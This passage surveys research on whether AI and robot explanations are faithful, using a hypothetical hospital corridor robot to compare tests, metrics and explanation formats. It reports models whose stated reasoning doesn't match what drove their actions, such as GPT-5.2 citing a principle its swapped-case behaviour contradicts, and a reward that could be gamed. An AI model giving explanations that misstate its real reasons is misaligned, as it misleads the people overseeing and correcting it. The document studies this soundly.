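Changing the situation is a harder test. Foutter and colleagues used Gemini to paint hazards such as a fire, an oncoming vehicle or a falling cyclist into 66 of the German scenes. The planner trained with Pinocchio changed its path appropriately in 31.8% of the scenes and its reasoning in 18.2%. Gemini judged that it recognised the hazard and responded because of it in only 7.6%, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo. Foutter and colleagues call this a 1.6-fold improvement, but the difference is about two scenes.

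The gap between 31.8% and 18.2% is more informative, because it means that in at least nine scenes the path changed in response to the hazard but the text did not. Someone who read those traces later wouldn't learn why the car had braked or swerved. None of the models had been trained on artificially generated images, so the rates may be lower than they would be with real hazards.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turn prediction into a general measure. If an explanation is faithful, it should help someone predict what the model will do in similar cases. They first ask a predictor to guess the model's answer to an altered question without the explanation and then with it, and calculate

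normalised gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

A gain of 1 means the explanation made every prediction correct, 0 means it didn't help, and a negative number means it made the predictions worse.

The test result for the corridor surrogate depends heavily on the altered cases. Suppose the nurse knows that the robot stopped at an estimate of 0.7 and, without an explanation, guesses that it always stops. One set of altered cases has six estimates close to the original (0.58, 0.62, 0.66, 0.68, 0.72 and 0.76). The other has ten estimates, from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.1.

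| What the nurse hears | Six close cases | Ten spread cases |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 3 right | 3 right |
| "It stops at 0.5 or more and otherwise alerts staff" | 3 right, gain 0 | 7 right, gain 0.57 |
| "It would have alerted staff below about 0.67" | 6 right, gain 1 | 9 right, gain 0.86 |

The surrogate looks quite useful on the widely spread cases, but close to the decision she asked about, it is no better than having no explanation. An engineer should test with scenes close to the event when explaining a single decision, and with a wider spread when describing the robot's general behaviour.

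Mayne and colleagues tested 18 language models on 7,000 pairs of questions, using five other language models as predictors. Each pair consisted of a question and a version of it with at most two features changed. The questions came from seven sets, including ones on heart disease, diabetes and breast cancer recurrence. The models' own explanations made predictions more accurate in every case, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, with normalised gains of 11 to 37%.

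Most of that benefit didn't require inside knowledge of the model. When Mayne and colleagues replaced a model's explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer, the gain fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, from a level of 30 to 36%. Models' explanations of their own answers were consistently more useful, but those from other models were still about nine-tenths as useful. A language model that explains a robot's action from the robot's log also has no access to the robot's network, so its account could help people predict the robot without drawing on anything inside that network.

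Although the explanations helped on average, between 5 and 15% were so misleading that all five predictors got the altered case wrong. In one moral dilemma, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it avoided active measures when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved into the men. Moral dilemmas had the lowest gain of the seven sets (6.0%) and diabetes the highest (42.8%). The low gain on moral dilemmas is discouraging for the corridor robot, whose choice also sets one person's risk against another's.

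### Changing the stated reason

The strongest of these tests changes only the stated reason and checks whether the action changes as the explanation implies. This is easy with an explicit model. According to the surrogate, the robot stopped because the estimate was at least 0.5. If an engineer lowers the estimate to 0.45, the robot alerts staff, as the surrogate predicts, so the reason seems to pass the test. But at 0.6 the robot doesn't stop, even though the stated reason still holds. The engineer therefore has to try values that leave the reason true as well as values that make it false.

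If the network writes a trace, the engineer can keep the camera image and replace the trace with "A person is kneeling to look for something. Next step: alert staff and go on." If the network still stops, the original words weren't needed for the stop.

Foutter and colleagues define a stricter standard, mechanistic faithfulness, under which the camera image may affect the action only through the text. If someone overwrites "keep lane" with "turn right", the car has to turn right, whatever the image shows. This seems too strict for a hospital. A corridor robot needs the image to stop at a safe distance from the person's legs, and no three-sentence trace would contain enough detail for that. It would be enough if the text determined which action the robot took and the image determined how it carried it out. Foutter and colleagues consider it generally impractical to train directly on interventions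 such as overwriting the text, so they train on consistency instead.

Replacing a trace can also change the action for reasons unrelated to the trace's content. Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, studied a language model, Qwen3-8B, that follows a group conversation and decides at each point whether to speak or stay silent. About 13% of the points call for speaking. Like the corridor robot, the model has to decide whether to interrupt, and someone may want to know why either system did nothing.

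When Mendi and Bent cut the model's reasoning off halfway, 27.7% of its decisions changed. When they replaced the reasoning with neutral filler of the same length, 40.3% changed. The first figure alone is not good evidence that the reasoning mattered, because this model speaks at nearly every opportunity without any reasoning, and disturbing the usual format pushed it in that direction whatever the words were. The difference of 12.6 percentage points is a better estimate of what the first half of the reasoning contributed, and it is modest but statistically reliable. An engineer who swaps the corridor robot's trace should likewise try meaningless text of the same length before drawing any conclusion.

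Mendi and Bent also tried to train the model to depend more on its reasoning. A correct decision earned a reward of 1, or 1.3 if the model decided differently when its reasoning was cut short. This produced no measurable improvement. The filler-adjusted effect was 0.126 before training, and 0.080, 0.110 and 0.063 after three training runs with this reward. Three runs that rewarded only correct decisions gave 0.046, −0.070 and 0.110, so chance differences between runs were larger than any difference between the rewards. A manufacturer's report of more faithful reasoning after one training run is therefore weak evidence. The reward probably failed because it had no filler comparison, so the model could earn the extra 0.3 by depending on the presence of text and not on its content.

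Other results in the same study are more favourable to reasoning traces. Mendi and Bent trained probes, simple classifiers that predict the coming decision from the network's internal activity. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the probes scored 0.664 before the reasoning began, barely better than a classifier given only the conversation (0.631). By the end of the reasoning they scored 0.976, and nearly all of the rise came in the last quarter. The model seems to have reached its decision while writing the reasoning, although probes can't prove that the network used the information they detected.

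In a version trained to decide without reasoning, the probes scored 0.997 as soon as the model had received the conversation. That version also made better decisions. Its macro-F1, which gives speaking and silence equal weight, was 0.620, compared with 0.536 for the version that reasoned. A hospital may find that a robot whose reasons it can inspect makes worse decisions than one without them.

Cheah and colleagues had more success with a reward based on omissions. They take a question such as why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report, insert the word "secretly", and see whether the model's answer changes, say from "to be helpful" to "to take credit". The model earns a reward if its explanation mentions the word when the answer changes and omits it otherwise. Training raised the correlation between whether an inserted word changed the answer and whether the explanation mentioned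 it from near zero to 0.536 for one model with 8 billion parameters and 0.404 for another.

This test can expose a reason the explanation left out, which swapping the stated reason can't do. In the corridor, an engineer could put a bright sleeve on a dummy. If the robot then stops instead of alerting staff, a faithful explanation has to mention the sleeve. Cheah and colleagues acknowledge that part of their gain may come from the model's decisions drifting towards old labels, because they determined which words mattered before training and didn't update this as the model changed. They also inserted opinions, such as a teacher's preferred answer, but they print the same scores for two different tests in that part of the paper, so those scores are hard to use.

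### Applying the tests to a medical robot

None of these studies used a medical robot. The driving and manipulation studies are the closest, because their models also turn images into movement, but Wu and colleagues report results from simulation, and Foutter and colleagues judged planned paths that no car drove. Mayne, Mendi and Cheah, each with colleagues, studied text models that choose between a few answers. Some answers were about patients, but none of the models controlled movement. Their percentages are weak evidence of how often a hospital robot's explanations would be unfaithful. The proof about consistency and the need for a filler comparison should still apply to medical robots, since neither depends on the task being driving or conversation.

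Explanations are harder to test on robots, partly because an engineer has to decide which actions count as the same. Stopping one metre from a person may or may not be equivalent to stopping three metres away. The robot would also receive different camera images after the first changed action, so testing a whole sequence of actions requires a simulator.

The robot may decide differently when the same scene is rerun. In the study by Mayne and colleagues, one model's answers varied so much between runs that even a perfect predictor could have reached a normalised gain of only 77.8%. The learned corridor robot preferred stopping by 0.46 to 0.44, a margin that slight camera noise might reverse. The engineer should therefore rerun the original scene several times with realistic noise before altering anything.

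Some medical robots are well suited to the strongest test. The low-level network of the gallbladder surgery robot SRT-H takes instructions as short phrases, so an engineer could keep the images the same, replace "move right arm to the right" with the opposite instruction, and see where the arm goes. This would be safe in a simulator or on an excised organ.

Mayne and colleagues warn that their measure covers the average case and may not give enough assurance where safety is critical. A good average is also weak evidence about the explanation of a single decision, such as the robot's stop at 14:32:07.

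### The dispute over unfaithful explanations in medicine

Some critics think medicine shouldn't use approximate explanations. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) sets out their case before answering it. The paper is mostly about programs that advise clinicians, for instance on whether an X-ray shows a lesion. "Post-hoc" there means that a second program reconstructs reasons for the first one's output. The clinician usually hasn't acted yet when the explanation is given, whereas the corridor robot has already stopped.

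According to Hatherley and colleagues, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that an explanation completely faithful to a model would equal the model, making the original unnecessary, so any separate explanation must be wrong somewhere. Babic and colleagues concluded in 2021 that such explanations offer only "ersatz" understanding, a rationalisation that discourages further questions. Critics of these explanations can also cite a 2018 study in which explanation methods produced reassuring results even for untrained models.

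They add that many explanations are shallow, since a saliency map shows which parts of an image a network uses but not how it uses them. Knowing how a program reached its output also doesn't show that the output is correct. Several experiments suggest that explanations can fail to improve users' judgment of when to rely on a program, or even make it worse. Rudin proposes using interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes.

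Rudin shows that an explanation can't reproduce everything in a model, but an incomplete explanation can still be true. For example, "It would have alerted staff and gone on if the estimate had been between 1/13 and 2/3 and nothing else had changed" is much simpler than the explicit corridor model, yet exactly true of it. (Below 1/13, the robot would continue without alerting staff.) The nurse needs an answer that is correct about her contrast case, which an engineer can test.

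Hatherley and colleagues concede that post-hoc explanations don't replicate the system's reasoning, but deny that this makes them useless. One of their premises is that people rely on human experts' explanations even though these often fail to match how the experts reached their judgements. This is a fair objection to holding machines to a stricter standard than human experts. It is less reassuring after an accident, because investigators don't simply accept a nurse's account either. They compare it with the log and other witnesses' accounts.

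Their next premise is that false models can still give understanding, as idealisations do in science. They cite a 2021 experiment in which explanations helped people predict how a program's output would change when its input changed. The corridor surrogate partly supports this premise, because it is false but raises the nurse's correct predictions on the spread cases from three to seven. It doesn't help on the close cases, which concern the decision she asked about.

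Defenders of unfaithful explanations also argue from results. In a 2024 study of chest X-rays, radiologists who saw highlighted images were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at identifying lung lesions than those who had only the program's output. They were more likely to follow the program when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. This is probably the best evidence for the defenders' view, and it counters the claim that unfaithful explanations can't improve care. But the images helped radiologists with a decision they still had to make. Nobody can overrule the corridor robot's stop after the event, so an explanation of it has to be useful in some other way, such as for finding the cause.

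Hatherley and colleagues accept that an explanation doesn't prove an output correct. They suggest that an explanation, combined with information about the system's reliability, training data, known weaknesses and designers, can justify a clinician's decision to rely on the system. Such information could help justify using the robot on the ward, but it wouldn't show why the robot stayed with the person instead of alerting staff.

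In the last part of their defence, Hatherley and colleagues argue that human explanations can also be biased and inspire too much confidence, and that designers can reduce the risk of harm, for example by making users form their own judgement before they see the program's. They also call for training, monitoring after a system enters use, and other measures alongside explanations.

One of their footnotes describes a manager who rejects a proposal and blames the budget, but is really worried about losing influence. The lack of money may be a good justification, but they acknowledge that it is a poor guide to action, because the manager would still refuse if the money appeared. A hospital that acts on an unfaithful explanation has the same problem. If a language model attributes the robot's stop to a suspected fall when the real cause was a reflection from a wet patch, staff might retrain the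 fall detector, and the robot would still stop at the next wet patch.

Rudin's remedy would avoid some of this. With a corridor robot built around the explicit decision model, an engineer could see why it chose stopping over alerting. The 0.7 would still come from a neural network interpreting camera images, and an interpretable replacement for the network might recognise falls less accurately. Hatherley and colleagues note that transparent models can perform worse than opaque ones. A hospital could reasonably ask for readable rules where the robot weighs one patient against another, and accept a tested but imperfect explanation of how the camera software produced its estimate.

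## Shortening the explanation and checking what readers take from it

A nurse in the middle of a shift won't read a table of scores. She will probably get a sentence or two, so the writer has to decide what to leave out. The law can also require brevity. The writer can explain only the comparison she asked about, describe the situation in less detail, or keep only the most important reasons. Any of these can produce a sentence that is true but misleads her about what the robot will do next time.

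### Answering only the comparison

Robots that choose from a library of written plans show clearly how naming an alternative shortens an answer. Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, builds explanations for such systems from the goals an action served, the facts that made it possible or ruled out other options, and the preferences between options that were all available. (BDI stands for belief-desire-intention.)

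In Winikoff's example, an agent can get coffee from a kitchen, a colleague's office or a shop. The kitchen requires a staff card, and the agent fetches its own. If someone asks why the agent got its own card, the software returns six items, including that the colleague, Ann, was not in her office and that the agent ranked kitchen coffee above shop coffee. If they ask why it got its own card instead of a colleague's, the software returns two items: the agent's own card was available, and the agent ranked it above a colleague's.

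The software drops every goal and condition that the two actions share. It also drops whatever made the earlier steps possible, on the assumption that a person who asks about one step did not object to the steps before it. If the person names no alternative, the software keeps any reason that is relevant to at least one action the agent could have taken at that point.

Suppose the corridor robot worked this way. When it detects a shape, it can drive on or, if someone may have fallen, respond. It can respond by stopping or by alerting staff and going on. The full answer to "Why did it stop?" might then have six items:

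- It had an antibiotic to deliver.
- Its battery was charged.
- There was room to stop.
- Someone may have fallen.
- Responding ranked above driving on.
- Staying ranked above alerting staff.

When the nurse asks why the robot stopped instead of alerting staff, only two of these remain: there was room to stop, and staying ranked higher. The possible fall is left out because it was a condition for both actions. This is consistent with Lipton's difference condition, but the nurse learns almost nothing from "it stayed because staying ranked higher." Winikoff notes that programmers can also record the effects behind each preference. The answer could then include effects such as less harm to the person on the floor and a later antibiotic for someone else.

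A contrastive explanation cuts more from a long full explanation than from a short one. Winikoff generated 1,000 random plan libraries and found that the typical contrastive explanation stopped getting longer once the full explanation had more than about ten items.

### Describing the situation more coarsely

A state in a Markov decision process may specify dozens of facts. Khan, Poupart and Black (2009), in *Minimal Sufficient Explanations for Factored Markov Decision Processes*, leave some of these facts unspecified and call the resulting group of states a scenario. "Someone is lying in the corridor" would be a scenario covering every battery level, time of day and medicine the robot might be carrying. One system they explain guides people with dementia through handwashing, and the explanations are for caregivers who want to check that it is working properly.

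A description is too coarse if it covers situations in which the robot acts differently. "A person may have fallen" is true whether the robot's estimate is 0.1 or 0.7, but the corridor robot alerts staff and keeps going at 0.1, while it stops at 0.7. An engineer can catch this by running the model on several situations that fit the description.

An explanation of a whole journey can also skip the decisions that made little difference. *Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations* (Chen, Boggess and Feng, 2020) explains a robot's route only at "critical" states, where the values of the best and worst available actions differ by more than a chosen threshold. The corridor stop is critical at any threshold below 41.5, because the best action scores −28.5 and the worst −70.

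The gap between the two best actions doesn't affect this test. If the robot couldn't have driven on, its only options would have been stopping and alerting, which are one point apart. With a threshold of 5, the explanation would then leave out the decision, even though it mattered a good deal to the person on the floor and the patient waiting for the antibiotic.

### The smallest set of reasons that is enough

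Khan and colleagues originally defined a minimal sufficient explanation as the smallest set of facts that proves an action to be the best one. Each fact combines a scenario's reward with the number of times the robot can expect to reach that scenario. For every fact left out, the calculation assumes the worst reward possible:

V_MSE = Σ λᵢ · rᵢ (facts included) + Σ λᵢ · rᵢ,min (facts left out)

Here λᵢ is the expected number of visits to scenario i, rᵢ is its reward, and rᵢ,min is the lowest possible value of that reward. The software adds the most useful facts first and stops when V_MSE is higher than the score of every alternative.

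For the corridor stop, the worst values are −100 for harm, −20 for delay and −5 for a false alarm, so an explanation with no facts starts at −125. The following facts raise this number.

| Fact added | V_MSE so far | Higher than continuing (−70)? | Higher than alerting (−29.5)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −125 | No | No |
| If someone has fallen (0.7), stopping limits the harm to 10 | −62 | Yes | No |
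| If nobody has fallen (0.3), there is no harm | −32 | Yes | No |
| If someone has fallen (0.7), there is no false alarm | −28.5 | Yes | Yes |

One fact is enough to show that stopping is better than continuing, but all three are needed to show that stopping is also better than alerting staff. Khan and colleagues point out that a relatively long explanation indicates that at least one other action would have been nearly as good.

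Their results mostly fit this. They also explained 182 recommendations from a program that recommends university courses. Of these, 134 needed one fact and 48 needed two. On average, the competing choice was worth 46% as much as the recommended one when one fact was enough, and 81% as much when two were necessary. In the handwashing system, no explanation needed more than six of the 19 possible facts. The competing action's value rose from 51% of the recommended action's with two facts to 69% with six, although not at every step.

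Juozapaitis and colleagues use a less strict definition, based on the score differences between the chosen action and one alternative. The differences that count against the chosen action add up to its disadvantage d. The positive part of the explanation, MSX⁺, is the smallest set of favourable differences whose sum exceeds d.

The negative part of the explanation, MSX⁻, shows why every reason in MSX⁺ is necessary. Removing the smallest reason from MSX⁺ leaves a total, v, that is too small to outweigh all the unfavourable differences. MSX⁻ is the smallest set of unfavourable differences whose combined size exceeds v. If several sets are equally small, the one with the largest total is used.

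| Step | Stopping compared with continuing | Stopping compared with alerting |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable differences | Harm 63 | Harm 21 |
| Unfavourable differences | Delay 20, false alarm 1.5 | Delay 20 |
| Disadvantage d | 21.5 | 20 |
| MSX⁺ | Harm | Harm |
| v | 0 | 0 |
| MSX⁻ | Delay | Delay |
| Margin | 41.5 | 1 |

Harm to the person is sufficient against both alternatives, so an engineer could answer either question with "A person may have fallen." Under the older definition, the length of the explanation shows that the decision was close. Under the newer one, the explanation is the same two words, "harm" and "delay", whether the margin is 41.5 points or one.

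The explanation's length also depends on how the designer divided the score. Suppose the software stored harm as two components, two thirds injury and one third distress, without changing the robot's behaviour. The 42 points for injury would still be enough in the comparison with continuing. In the comparison with alerting, injury would provide only 14 points, less than the 20 for delay, so the explanation would need to include distress as well.

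### What "A person may have fallen" leaves out

The sentence is true and meets a formal standard of sufficiency, but the nurse could draw several wrong conclusions from it.

| Missing information | In the corridor case | What the nurse might wrongly assume |
|---|---|---|
| The margin | Stopping scored one point more than alerting | The robot always stays with someone who may have fallen |
| The amount of uncertainty | The estimate was 0.7, and the threshold for stopping was about 0.67 | The camera had clearly identified a fall |
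| The option it nearly chose | Alerting staff and going on | The robot could only stop or drive past |
| The patient who waited | The delay counted for 20 points | Staying had no cost for anyone else |

Including MSX⁻ would add the waiting patient back to the explanation: "A person may have fallen, although stopping delayed another patient's medicine." This version is fairer, but the nurse still couldn't tell from it that the decision was close.

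Three sentences are enough to restore all four:

"The robot estimated a 70% chance that someone had fallen, so it stopped and stayed. If its estimate had been slightly lower, below about 67%, it would have alerted staff and gone on. Stopping made another patient wait for an urgent antibiotic, and the robot's scoring gave that delay almost as much weight as the extra protection for the person on the floor."

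This version still leaves out who chose the weights and whether the camera's 70% estimates are right 70% of the time. An engineer could write it only for a robot with an explicit decision model. The learned controller's outputs of 0.46 and 0.44 would justify saying "It came very close to alerting staff", but they wouldn't justify stating the 67% threshold or comparing the weights.

### What readers do with short explanations

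People don't always like shorter explanations. Chen and colleagues recruited 100 participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant saw three grid maps showing a robot's best route. For each map, they rated each of seven conditions, ranging from no explanation to a full paragraph, on how well they understood it and how much they trusted it to be correct.

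Participants rated their understanding higher when the explanation for a move added that it led to the shortest route or left the most options open. The shortest-route reason also raised trust, but the other reason hardly did. Participants spent less time on an explanation that covered only the critical moves than on a list of every move, but they rated their understanding and trust lower. When they had to choose, 57.7% preferred the full list and 26.3% preferred the explanation of critical moves.

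The full list contained only moves, such as going south and then east, with no reasons for them. Chen and colleagues suspect that participants trusted it more because it seemed to contain more support. A hospital could therefore make an explanation more popular by adding details that don't help explain the decision.

The study is weak evidence about understanding because participants only rated their own understanding. Its abstract reports that contrastive explanations improved understanding, but the version that combined all the researchers' techniques did not improve it in the way they had predicted. None of the sample explanations named a rejected move, so the study hardly tested contrasts in the nurse's sense. The statistical tests also treated 2,100 ratings from 100 people as if each came from a different person. The reported age groups add up to only 94 people.

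Winikoff did name the alternatives. He recruited 161 people online and excluded those who failed attention checks or gave inconsistent answers about trust, which left 104. The participants read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone in three situations each. One group received full explanations, one received contrastive explanations and one received none.

Participants who read contrastive explanations trusted the systems more than those who read full ones. The median trust rating was 3.5 against 3.0 out of 5 for the pancake robot and 3.67 against 3.17 for the drone, though the drone result only just reached statistical significance. When everyone saw both versions at the end, they preferred the contrastive explanation in two situations, preferred the full one in two others, and had no clear preference in the remaining two. The two groups did not differ in how they rated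 the explanations' quality or level of detail.

A badly chosen contrast can spoil an explanation. In one situation where people preferred the full version, the robot had flipped a pancake with a spatula, and the contrastive explanation compared this with tossing it in the air. It left out that the pancake was ready to flip, because that was a reason for both actions. Winikoff suggests that participants had never expected a toss. A nurse who wonders about the alert would have the same problem if told why the robot didn't drive on.

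In two situations, people who received a full explanation were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who received none. Winikoff concludes that long or poor explanations can reduce trust. That may be right, but lower confidence isn't necessarily bad. If the nurse learns that stopping scored one point higher than the next-best option, she should be less sure it was the right choice than if she had heard only that someone may have fallen.

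Ratings of trust and understanding don't show whether a reader can work out what the robot will do. In *What Would I Do If...?*, Love, Andriella and Alenyà tested this with a robot that stood in a university building's entrance hall for 32 hours over four days and tried to attract people's attention. Anyone who came over could take a short test on its tablet. They analysed the results of 92 participants after excluding 23 who had interacted with the robot before.

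The tablet showed a photograph of the robot's latest decision. One group read only what the robot had done, such as trying to get person A to talk to it. Another group also read a reason, such as A looking at the robot. The last group read the reason and a counterfactual, for example that the robot would have tried person B if A had not been looking. All the groups then predicted what the robot would do if another person, Bob, were in the scene. A correct answer scored 1, "I don't know" scored 0 and a wrong answer scored −1.

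| What participants read | Number of people | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| The decision only | 30 | 0.06 |
| The decision and a reason | 31 | 0.23 |
| The decision, a reason and a counterfactual | 31 | 0.03 |

Love and colleagues conclude that giving the reason helped but adding the counterfactual cancelled the benefit. They suggest that the extra sentence may have been too much to take in, or may have made people think the robot wanted to talk to B and had settled for A.

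The evidence is weaker than this conclusion suggests. Individual scores varied by about 0.9 around each average, so differences of 0.17 and 0.20 could easily arise by chance in groups of this size. Both differences were statistically significant in the researchers' regression, but it explained only about 7% of the variation between all three groups. The software also chose the reason at random when several were available, and nobody had asked about the alternative in the counterfactual.

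Even so, the result is a reason for caution about the three-sentence version, because its second sentence is a counterfactual. That counterfactual may work better for the nurse because it concerns the alternative she asked about. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment that gives some support for this. In it, 628 participants chose physical exercises for other people, and most of the participants had advice from an AI program.

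Some participants read a list of reasons for the program's choice of exercise, while others read how it differed from the choice people usually make. The second group became better at making such choices on their own, and their decisions with the program's help were no less accurate. Comparing the program's choice with a randomly selected exercise seemed to help less, but the difference was only marginally significant. The study measured short-term learning of a task that participants were doing themselves, rather than their understanding of a robot's past action.

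### When readers trust the machine too much

A short, confident explanation may also discourage people from checking. *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, a white paper from the American surgical society SAGES, describes automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated systems, which can lead surgeons to accept a wrong recommendation without enough scrutiny.

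A recent experiment suggests that this could be common. STITCHES's *The surgeon in the loop* (2026), a newsletter summary of a *Surgical Endoscopy* paper by Morais, Godbole and colleagues, reports that 19 surgeons looked at still images from robotic gallbladder operations with overlays suggesting where to cut. They accepted 43 of the 71 wrong suggestions (60.6%) and 76.9% of the correct ones, so they were only somewhat more likely to accept a suggestion when it was correct.

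The researchers made the overlays themselves instead of using a real AI system, and the surgeons saw still images, so they couldn't move the tissue to see what lay behind it. Some surgeons might have chosen the wrong place to cut even without an overlay, so the 60.6% isn't the share of errors that the overlays caused.

Other studies of doctors give very different figures, partly because they count different things. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the proportion of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust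 the rest.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Aubreville, 2026) reports an automation bias rate of only 7% among 28 pathology experts who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in images. This rate includes only cases in which an expert first gave a correct answer alone and then changed it because of wrong advice, whereas the surgeons' figure includes every wrong suggestion they accepted. Time pressure didn't make the pathology experts abandon correct answers more often, but it seemed to make their errors worse.

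A cutting overlay makes a suggestion without explaining it. The surgeon also sees it before acting, whereas the nurse hears about a stop that has already happened. The earlier experiments that Buçinca and colleagues review provide more direct evidence on explanations. In a range of tasks, people who received an AI program's recommendation with a one-sided explanation still followed wrong advice too often. *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that fluent, confident language from generative models could plausibly make automation bias more likely, although the studies it found had not tested this directly.

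For the nurse, the danger is probably in how she responds to the next incident. If she has heard only that the robot stopped because a person may have fallen, she may assume that it stays with anyone who might have fallen. The next time she sees it near someone on the floor, she might finish what she is doing before going to help. But if the robot's estimate were 0.6, it would send an alert and leave, and the person would be alone until someone came.

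### Asking readers to predict the next choice

A hospital can find out whether an explanation creates this kind of misunderstanding by asking a few nurses to read it and predict what the robot would do in similar situations. The table gives five questions for the corridor robot. The reader's answers are hypothetical and assume that the reader takes each explanation at face value.

| Situation | What the robot does | After "A person may have fallen" | After the three-sentence version |
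|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate of 90%, same antibiotic | Stops | Stops | Stops |
| Estimate of 60%, same antibiotic | Alerts and goes on | Stops | Alerts and goes on |
| Estimate of 70%, routine delivery (delay cost 5) | Stops | Stops | Stops |
| Estimate of 70%, more urgent medicine (delay cost 25) | Alerts and goes on | Stops | Alerts and goes on |
| Estimate of 5%, same antibiotic | Continues | Stops | Alerts and goes on |

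The reader of the short sentence gets two of the five right. Someone who knew only that the robot had stopped, and guessed that it always stops, would do equally well. The reader of the longer version gets four right, a normalised gain of 0.67 over that guess. The remaining mistake shows that the three sentences give a reader no reason to expect the robot to drive on when a fall seems very unlikely. If nurses need to know that, the explanation needs another sentence.

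The correct answers have to come from running the robot's own software on each situation. If the engineer derives them from the explanation instead, a false explanation will pass whenever readers understand it. Readers should also be able to answer "I don't know", as in the study by Love and colleagues, so that a lucky guess doesn't look like understanding.

It would also help to give some nurses an empty explanation, such as "The robot stopped because stopping was the best available action." If they predict as well as the nurses who read the real explanation, the real one isn't improving predictions. They may also rate the empty one as clear and trustworthy, which would be a good reason not to rely on ratings.

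A dozen nurses are too few to measure a small difference between two wordings, since even 92 participants were barely enough in the entrance hall study. But testing an explanation on a dozen nurses can still reveal a common misunderstanding. If nine of them expect the robot to stay with someone when its estimate is 60%, for example, the engineer can rewrite the explanation before anyone relies on it.

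## Justifying a choice that helps one patient at another's cost

Even if the nurse understands the three-sentence explanation, she can still ask whether the robot was right to stop, and the log doesn't contain the answer. The robot stopped because a designer had set the penalty for delay at 20, a number the patient waiting for the antibiotic had no say in. At 22, it would have alerted staff and continued, and an engineer could have explained that choice just as accurately.

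A justification needs a standard for how the robot ought to act, and reasonable people hold different ones.

| Standard | Continue | Alert staff and go on | Stop and stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add up the expected harms and choose the best total | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| Never leave a person who may have fallen | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| Never delay urgent medicine | Allowed | Allowed | Wrong |

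The medicine rule alone would let the robot drive past the person on the floor. It supports alerting staff only when combined with some concern for that person.

The two standards that support stopping happen to agree in this case. If the medicine were more urgent, with a delay cost of 25, alerting staff would give the best total, but the rule about fallen people would still require the robot to stay. If a hospital told the family "our robots never leave someone who may have fallen," it would be offering a respectable argument for the stop but misdescribing the robot.

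### Reasons for an action and reasons behind it

Philosophers distinguish motivating reasons, which move someone to act, from normative reasons, which count in favour of an action whether or not anyone acts on them. In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) give the example of John, who suspects he has a blood-borne disease and donates blood because the blood service will test it. His wish to find out explains his donation but doesn't justify it, because his doctor could have tested him without putting anyone else at risk.

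Babic and colleagues argue that people affected by automated decisions need a justification more than an explanation. They give the example of a simple, open program for allocating donor organs that weighs all the proper factors but also marks down anyone who drives a red sports car. People trust this program less because they understand it. Doctors, on the other hand, prescribe paracetamol although nobody fully knows how it works. Babic and colleagues conclude that people can trust a reliable and justifiable system even if nobody can explain it. They compare the reviewer of such a system to an appeal judge, who asks whether the reasons given for a ruling are sound rather than trying to discover what really motivated the trial judge.

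The comparison works less well for a robot that will be back in the corridor tomorrow. Suppose a learned controller stopped the robot because of a reflection on the floor, and someone happened to be lying beside the reflection. That stop was justifiable, but the next one, for a wet floor with nobody on it, won't be. Babic and colleagues can fairly answer that such a robot isn't reliable, but finding that out takes the kind of testing that an explanation of the cause would have prompted.

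Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2021), in *Explaining in Time*, demand more from robots that share space with people. An explanation should accurately cover what caused the action, what purpose it served and which norms the robot took into account. For the corridor robot, the cause is the 0.7 estimate and the scores calculated from it. The purpose is to protect the person on the floor and then finish the delivery. On norms, an accurate explanation has to admit that the robot has no rule about fallen people, only numbers that weigh their safety against delay.

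Arnold and colleagues object to explanations that mention a norm that the robot's software doesn't represent. They call it crass and manipulative for a robot to say "I'm sorry if I've hurt you, I'm just trying to help" when nothing in its software represents helping. They describe a delivery robot in Pittsburgh that waited at a crossing and blocked the dropped kerb that a student in a wheelchair needed to get off the road. The robot had a map and a traffic signal to wait for but no concept of being in someone's way, and its makers promised to change the map.

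The two positions are compatible if the hospital tells the family why the robot stopped and separately explains why the hospital thinks stopping was right, without pretending that the robot reasoned the same way.

Justifying the stop also means defending the weight of 20. According to Babic and colleagues, a justification can rest on the process behind a decision, its outcomes, or both. A hospital could show that nurses, doctors and patients' representatives had agreed on the weights beforehand, or that over a year the robots' stops had prevented more harm than the late medicines had caused. If a technician chose 20 because it was a round number, the hospital could defend it only by its outcomes.

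### Putting the norms into the robot

If an explanation may cite only norms that the robot contains, the obvious remedy is to put some in. Arnold and colleagues write them in a temporal logic, a formal language with operators for "always", "eventually" and "until". Their example is a shopping robot that has to leave the shop holding as many items as possible, but can afford only one of the two on sale. It also has a rule against shoplifting: at every moment, it must not be the case that the robot has left the shop holding something it hasn't bought. A corridor version would be

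G ¬(fallen(x) ∧ left(x))

where G means "now and at all later times" and ¬ means "not", so the robot must never have left a person x who has fallen.

Each norm has a priority and a weight. The robot never breaks a higher-priority norm to satisfy a lower one, however many breaches of the lower one this causes. If two norms have equal priority, it prefers k₁ breaches of the first to k₂ breaches of the second when k₁w₁ < k₂w₂, where w₁ and w₂ are their weights. The original corridor robot will trade any norm against any other. If the fallen-person norm had a higher priority than the rest, "it stayed because it never leaves someone who has fallen" would become a true explanation.

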